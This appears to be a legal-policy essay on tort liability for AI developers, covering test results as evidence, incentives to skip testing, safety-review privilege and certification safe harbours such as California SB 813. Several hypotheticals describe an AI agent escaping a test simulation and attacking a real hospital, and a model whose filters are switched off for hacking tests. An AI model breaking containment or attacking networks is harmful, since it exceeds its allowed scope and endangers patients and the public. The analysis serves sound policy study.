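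Private contractors cannot count on sharing a government's immunity. Lockheed claimed that immunity and the court refused, partly because there was no evidence that the government had chosen the site or told the company how to run the test. The court said it would have refused even if the government had done so, but that part of the ruling is less secure today. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence to some design claims when they follow reasonably precise government specifications. A testing firm that designs its own test environment would still find that defence hard to use.

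### A mistake at the hospital

Suppose there is no U. Before selling its security service, P wants to know how well the service can attack a hospital's network. P hires a small testing company, C, to try it on a simulated hospital. D hosts the model and switches off its filters for the test at P's request. C mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet, and the agent attacks a real hospital. The patients again suffer $50 million of harm.

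C is the easiest defendant to hold liable. If disconnecting the test would have cost $100,000 and reduced the chance of hitting a real hospital from 1% to 0.1%, preventing $450,000 of expected harm, then C was careless not to disconnect it.

P is liable if it chose C carelessly or gave it bad instructions. Even if P did neither, the patients could argue that attacking networks is especially dangerous work and that P must answer for C's mistake. The claim against D depends on what D did before it switched off the filters. A careful developer would at least have asked who was running the test and how they would contain the model. If D asked and C lied, D has a good defence.

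The patients will want to keep D in the case because C has only $2 million and P has $6 million. Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to C, 20% to P and 30% to D. D would pay $15 million under several liability and $42 million under joint and several liability. D's percentage is higher here than in the original case, where U bore half of the responsibility, even though D may have done less wrong here.

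The patients may also have a product liability claim against D, because D had licensed the model to P commercially before the test. They would have to show that a defect in the model caused the attack. That would be difficult if C had given the agent the real hospital's address, but much easier if the agent had left the simulation despite clear instructions to stay inside it.

If C had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent had still escaped, a negligence claim would not help the patients. They would then rely on *Smith*, and could argue that C and P were both strictly liable, since anyone who knowingly hires a contractor for an abnormally dangerous activity can be liable to the same extent as the contractor. In either version, the hospital would probably have to pay its own clean-up costs, and the computer-intrusion laws would be unlikely to help because nobody meant to attack it.

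## Test results as evidence, and the effect of liability on testing

Most capability tests cause no injuries, but they leave records. If U later uses P's service to attack the hospital, the patients' lawyers will ask D for the records of every test it ran on the model. The results could help either side, and D knows this when it decides whether to run a test.

### When D found the danger

Suppose the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 18 of 20 runs, and D released it three months later with no new safeguards. D could hardly argue that an attack on a real hospital was unforeseeable. The result would also help the patients prove causation, because it shows the model was capable of the attack.

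The test result could also expose D to punitive damages. Courts normally look for recklessness before awarding them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that such awards depend on whether a company knew of the danger and released the product anyway, but that is a little too simple, because every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people. D would probably be reckless if it ignored the result, but not if it added safeguards that it had good reason to trust.

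A bad test result can be evidence of care if the developer then fixes the problem. OpenAI, for example, could point to the changes it made to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to defend their public warnings similarly, by arguing that they spoke about the dangers often and worked to reduce them.

### When the model passed

OpenAI has already used test results as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that ChatGPT drew him away from the people who could have supported him. They claim strict product liability and negligence, each for the product's design and for failure to warn.

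In its formal answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing" before release, including on users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, but found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, which makes their testing central to the defence.

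The Raines reply that the testing was inadequate. Their lawyers told TIME that OpenAI spent a week on testing instead of months, and Florida makes the same allegation. A jury could accept that GPT-4o passed every test and still decide that the tests were too short or measured the wrong thing.

The value of a test result as evidence also depends on the pass mark. TIME reports that OpenAI's guidelines in 2022 told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company changed them to tell the chatbot to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. A model that kept talking would have broken the first rule but could have complied with the second. The hospital's patients should likewise check whether D's tests covered what U did. D's model might have refused all 500 direct requests to attack a hospital, while U spread his request over a long conversation,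 which D never tested.

Plaintiffs also use rushed testing as evidence of what the company knew. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff cites both the shortened testing and a warning from OpenAI safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ramakrishnan lists several other suits over suicides and killings that make similar allegations. In one of them, over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, the plaintiff alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If that is true, a business partner could be liable for relying on a test it knew was inadequate.

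Running no test would look even worse, especially if D's competitors all run one. But the patients would then have to prove what a test would have found.

### Telling P about the result

D can also give the result to P. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn people further down the chain by warning its immediate customer, but only if it is reasonable to rely on that customer to pass the warning on. In the hospital case, the patients could not have acted on a warning about D's model, so the result is useful only if P acts on it.

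Suppose D tells P that the model attacks any network it is pointed at, and recommends checking who owns the network. P ignores the advice. The jury might then move some of the responsibility from D to P, and it might do the opposite if D had kept the result to itself. With invented percentages, and U's share fixed at 50%, several liability would work out like this:

| What D did | D's share | P's share | D pays | P pays | Patients receive |
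|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told P | 10% | 40% | $5m | $6m | $11m |
| Withheld the result | 35% | 15% | $17.5m | $6m | $23.5m |

D saves $12.5 million by being open, but this hospital's patients end up worse off because P has only $6 million. Openness benefits patients mainly by making attacks less likely. Under joint and several liability, the patients would receive the full $50 million and D would pay $44 million whether or not it told P, so D's financial reason to tell P would be that P might prevent the attack.

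Telling P about a flaw does not excuse D from repairing it if only D can. A vague warning also doesn't help much. A sentence in the terms of use saying that the model "may be misused" gives P nothing to act on. Under section 7(c)(6) of the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a court considers whether the developer documented known limitations and remaining risks in a form that deployers can use. Under section 7(e), a model may be defective if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and failed to warn deployers adequately.

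### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If test results can be used to prove what a company knew, the company may reduce its risk of liability by not testing. Two law professors made this argument about toxic substances in 1997. Margaret Berger, in "Eliminating General Causation", explained why a corporation could rationally decide that testing and disclosure were against its interests. Wendy Wagner, in "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products", blamed the rule that victims must prove causation. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do the research, but if nobody does it, the victims may have no case.

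Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI developers, who already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their models and gain another from the prospect of lawsuits. A diligent company can present its tests as proof of reasonable care, but the same records may help plaintiffs show causation and support punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators counter this pressure by requiring tests and disclosure. Ramakrishnan says AI developers face no such regime. That claim is now overstated, since the EU requires model evaluations and California has a disclosure law, though American requirements are still fairly light. He also warns against assuming that AI companies care only about money.

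The following figures are invented, but they show how the incentive works. D can run a $1 million test before releasing a model.

- There is a 20% chance that the model has a weakness, which the test would reveal.
- If D leaves the weakness in place, there is a 50% chance of an attack that causes $50 million of harm.
- Repairing it would cost $5 million and reduce the chance of an attack to 10%.

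The test and any necessary repair would reduce the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million, at an expected cost to D of $2 million. D should therefore run the test, because the $4 million reduction in expected harm exceeds the expected cost.

But D compares the $2 million with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose that without a test, the victims have so little evidence that their chance of winning is only 30%. D then expects to pay $1.5 million. If D tests the model and makes the repair, assume that a court finds it careful and it owes nothing. D therefore expects to save $500,000 by skipping the test.

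If D ran the test and got a bad result, it would make the $5 million repair. Ignoring the result would leave a record that might give victims a 90% chance of winning and double the award through punitive damages, so D would expect to pay $45 million. The harsh treatment of companies that know about a danger makes D repair what it finds, but D can avoid the repair cost by not testing.

| Rule | D's expected cost without the test | With the test | Cheaper choice |
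|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.5m | $2m | Skip it |
| Negligence, with a presumption that raises the victims' chance to 60% if D did not test | $3m | $2m | Test |
| Negligence, with a certain $1m fine for not testing | $2.5m | $2m | Test |
| Strict liability, with a 40% chance for victims if D did not test and 90% if it did | $2m | $2.9m | Skip it |

If not testing increased D's liability, D would choose to test. Wagner proposed such a rule, under which courts would presume causation against a manufacturer that had not done basic testing. Berger's proposal went further. It would have dropped the usual proof of causation and made companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risk.

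### Would strict liability help?

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly solve the problem. A developer that is liable whether or not it was careful has less reason to hide what it knows. However, evidence that it knew about a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both, but compensation alone may not make companies careful enough.

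He also thinks strict liability could make matters worse. D's test would not count in its favor as evidence of care, but it could still help victims prove causation. In the example, D would have to pay for attacks that happen despite the repair, and its own records would make those claims easier to prove.

This depends on how much strict liability helps the victims of an untested model. If it raised their chance of winning to 60% instead of 40%, D would expect to pay $3 million without the test and $2.9 million with it, so it would narrowly prefer to test. Ramakrishnan has identified a real risk, but D could have reason either to test or to skip the test.

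His other argument concerns disasters that a company could never pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m |
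| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m |

The last column follows from his figures, since the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. The developer expects to lose $100 million if it does nothing, so it has reason to choose the advanced programme, which costs $50 million, if a court accepts that as reasonable care. But it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme to avoid the same loss, even though moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would prevent $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. Damages cannot give the developer enough reason to choose the comprehensive programme, which is a good argument for legal requirements.

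### Compulsory tests and missing records

A law that requires testing stops developers from choosing to stay ignorant, provided that the penalty is large enough. Requiring *good* testing is harder. OpenAI did test GPT-4o, and the Raines' complaint is about the quality of that testing. A detailed list of compulsory tests could also go out of date quickly, and developers might run only the tests on it.

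Under section 7(d) of the Future of Life Institute's bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable, although the section does not require testing. The factors include whether the people trying to make the model misbehave had enough independence, expertise, time and access. Testing for only a week could therefore count against a developer, even if the model passed. The court would also consider whether the developer retested the model after significant fine-tuning and documented any decision to release it despite known risks.

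One of the bill's factors favours evaluating a model's control mechanisms under realistic conditions, not only in a sandbox. Courts would need to apply it carefully after the attack on Hugging Face. They could avoid encouraging another escape by accepting tests on a realistic but isolated copy of a network.

Section 7(f) requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer cannot produce the relevant records, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Federal courts can already do this when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but Rule 37(e) requires them to find first that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The bill requires no such finding, and its duty to keep records starts before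 anyone expects a lawsuit.

A developer that never ran a test has no results to produce, so the inference could also apply to it. That would move D towards the second row of the earlier table. But the inference only concerns whether the model was defective, so the patients would still have to prove that the defect caused the attack, which is the part of the law that Wagner criticised. The EU's presumption for undisclosed evidence goes further on defectiveness, because the court must apply it.

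The duty to keep records also falls only on developers. In the hospital case, P has the records of U's account and of the missing ownership check, so a legislature should extend the duty to deployers, at least for services as dangerous as P's.

### Keeping safety reviews out of court

D might investigate more freely if plaintiffs could not obtain its internal reviews, but American law gives those reviews only limited protection. Attorney-client privilege protects D's confidential communications with its lawyers. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so D cannot hide a test result by sending it to a lawyer.

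Documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit have some protection too. But in 2020, after a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have wanted much the same report without any litigation. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to create a privilege for a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The court doubted that companies would stop doing such reviews just because plaintiffs might read them.

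A legislature could create a new privilege. Congress did this for medicine in 2005 by protecting certain analyses that hospitals and doctors send to approved patient safety organisations. The patient's original medical records remain available to the court. An AI law could similarly let engineers write frankly about why a model failed while keeping the scores and logs available to plaintiffs.

Protecting the scores as well would be a mistake. In the earlier example, D would still skip the test, because testing would cost $2 million and skipping it $1.5 million. Protecting the scores could also remove D's reason to act on a bad result. If the repair cost $10 million, and secrecy kept the victims' chance of winning at 30%, D would expect to pay only $7.5 million for leaving the weakness in place, and could knowingly choose not to repair it.

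### Protecting outside testers

Outside testers can find a weakness that the developer would rather not look for. They need some protection, because a developer could close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. They may also worry about laws against computer intrusion. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute security research done in good faith, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

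A statute could bar such claims against testers who act in good faith, limit the harm they might do and tell the developer before publishing a dangerous finding. It could also override confidentiality agreements that stop a tester from warning a deployer or regulator. Once a tester has reported a weakness, D can no longer claim that it did not know about the weakness.

The protection should not cover testers who carelessly injure outsiders or carelessly approve an unsafe product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A similar risk of being sued should give firms that certify AI models a reason to check them properly.

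### A safe harbour for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect developers from some tort claims if they submit to outside checks. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers each year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable if its own model escaped during a test.

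Developers might choose the most lenient private body, so Ball would let the commission revoke that body's licence. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a careless certifier, though a commission might hesitate to punish so many companies at once.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be equally unreasonable to hold an AI developer liable for everything people do with its AI. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more at fault. The telephone comparison suits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because the developer can monitor requests to a hosted model.

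The safe harbour would shift much of the loss to P and the patients. If D were certified and P were not, the patients could collect only P's $6 million. Ball allows for the possibility of certifying startups that sell heavily modified models, so P might qualify too. The patients could then recover nothing unless one of the exceptions applied.

Ball would accept two weaker versions. In one, full immunity would apply only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. This would remove liability for smaller disasters, which a developer can afford to pay for, and keep it for the largest, which might bankrupt the developer. The limit still makes some sense if the aim is to keep pressure on developers over catastrophes. In the other version, a certified developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but victims could rebut this with evidence.

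### What California enacted

California considered a similar plan in Senate Bill 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that the original bill protected everyone who used a certified model, including deployers, unless their misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier and where Ball was a fellow.

The committee's analysis objected that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that deployers would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could later accuse them of intentional harm. Immunity could therefore produce the same deliberate ignorance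 that Wagner and Berger criticised.

Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that certification prevents injuries, which is better than paying for them afterwards. Ball adds that only about half the money in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but the vaccine scheme compensates injured people, so the comparison supports immunity for developers only if they are covered by a similar fund. In the earlier example, immunity would not persuade D to test, because a careful D already expects to owe nothing under negligence. Immunity would be worth more if courts often wrongly found careful developers negligent.

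In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers only. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. Under section 8898.4(b), an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. D could show the jury its audit, and the patients could argue that the audit did not address the relevant issue.

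The audits are voluntary, and failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an official verifier. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
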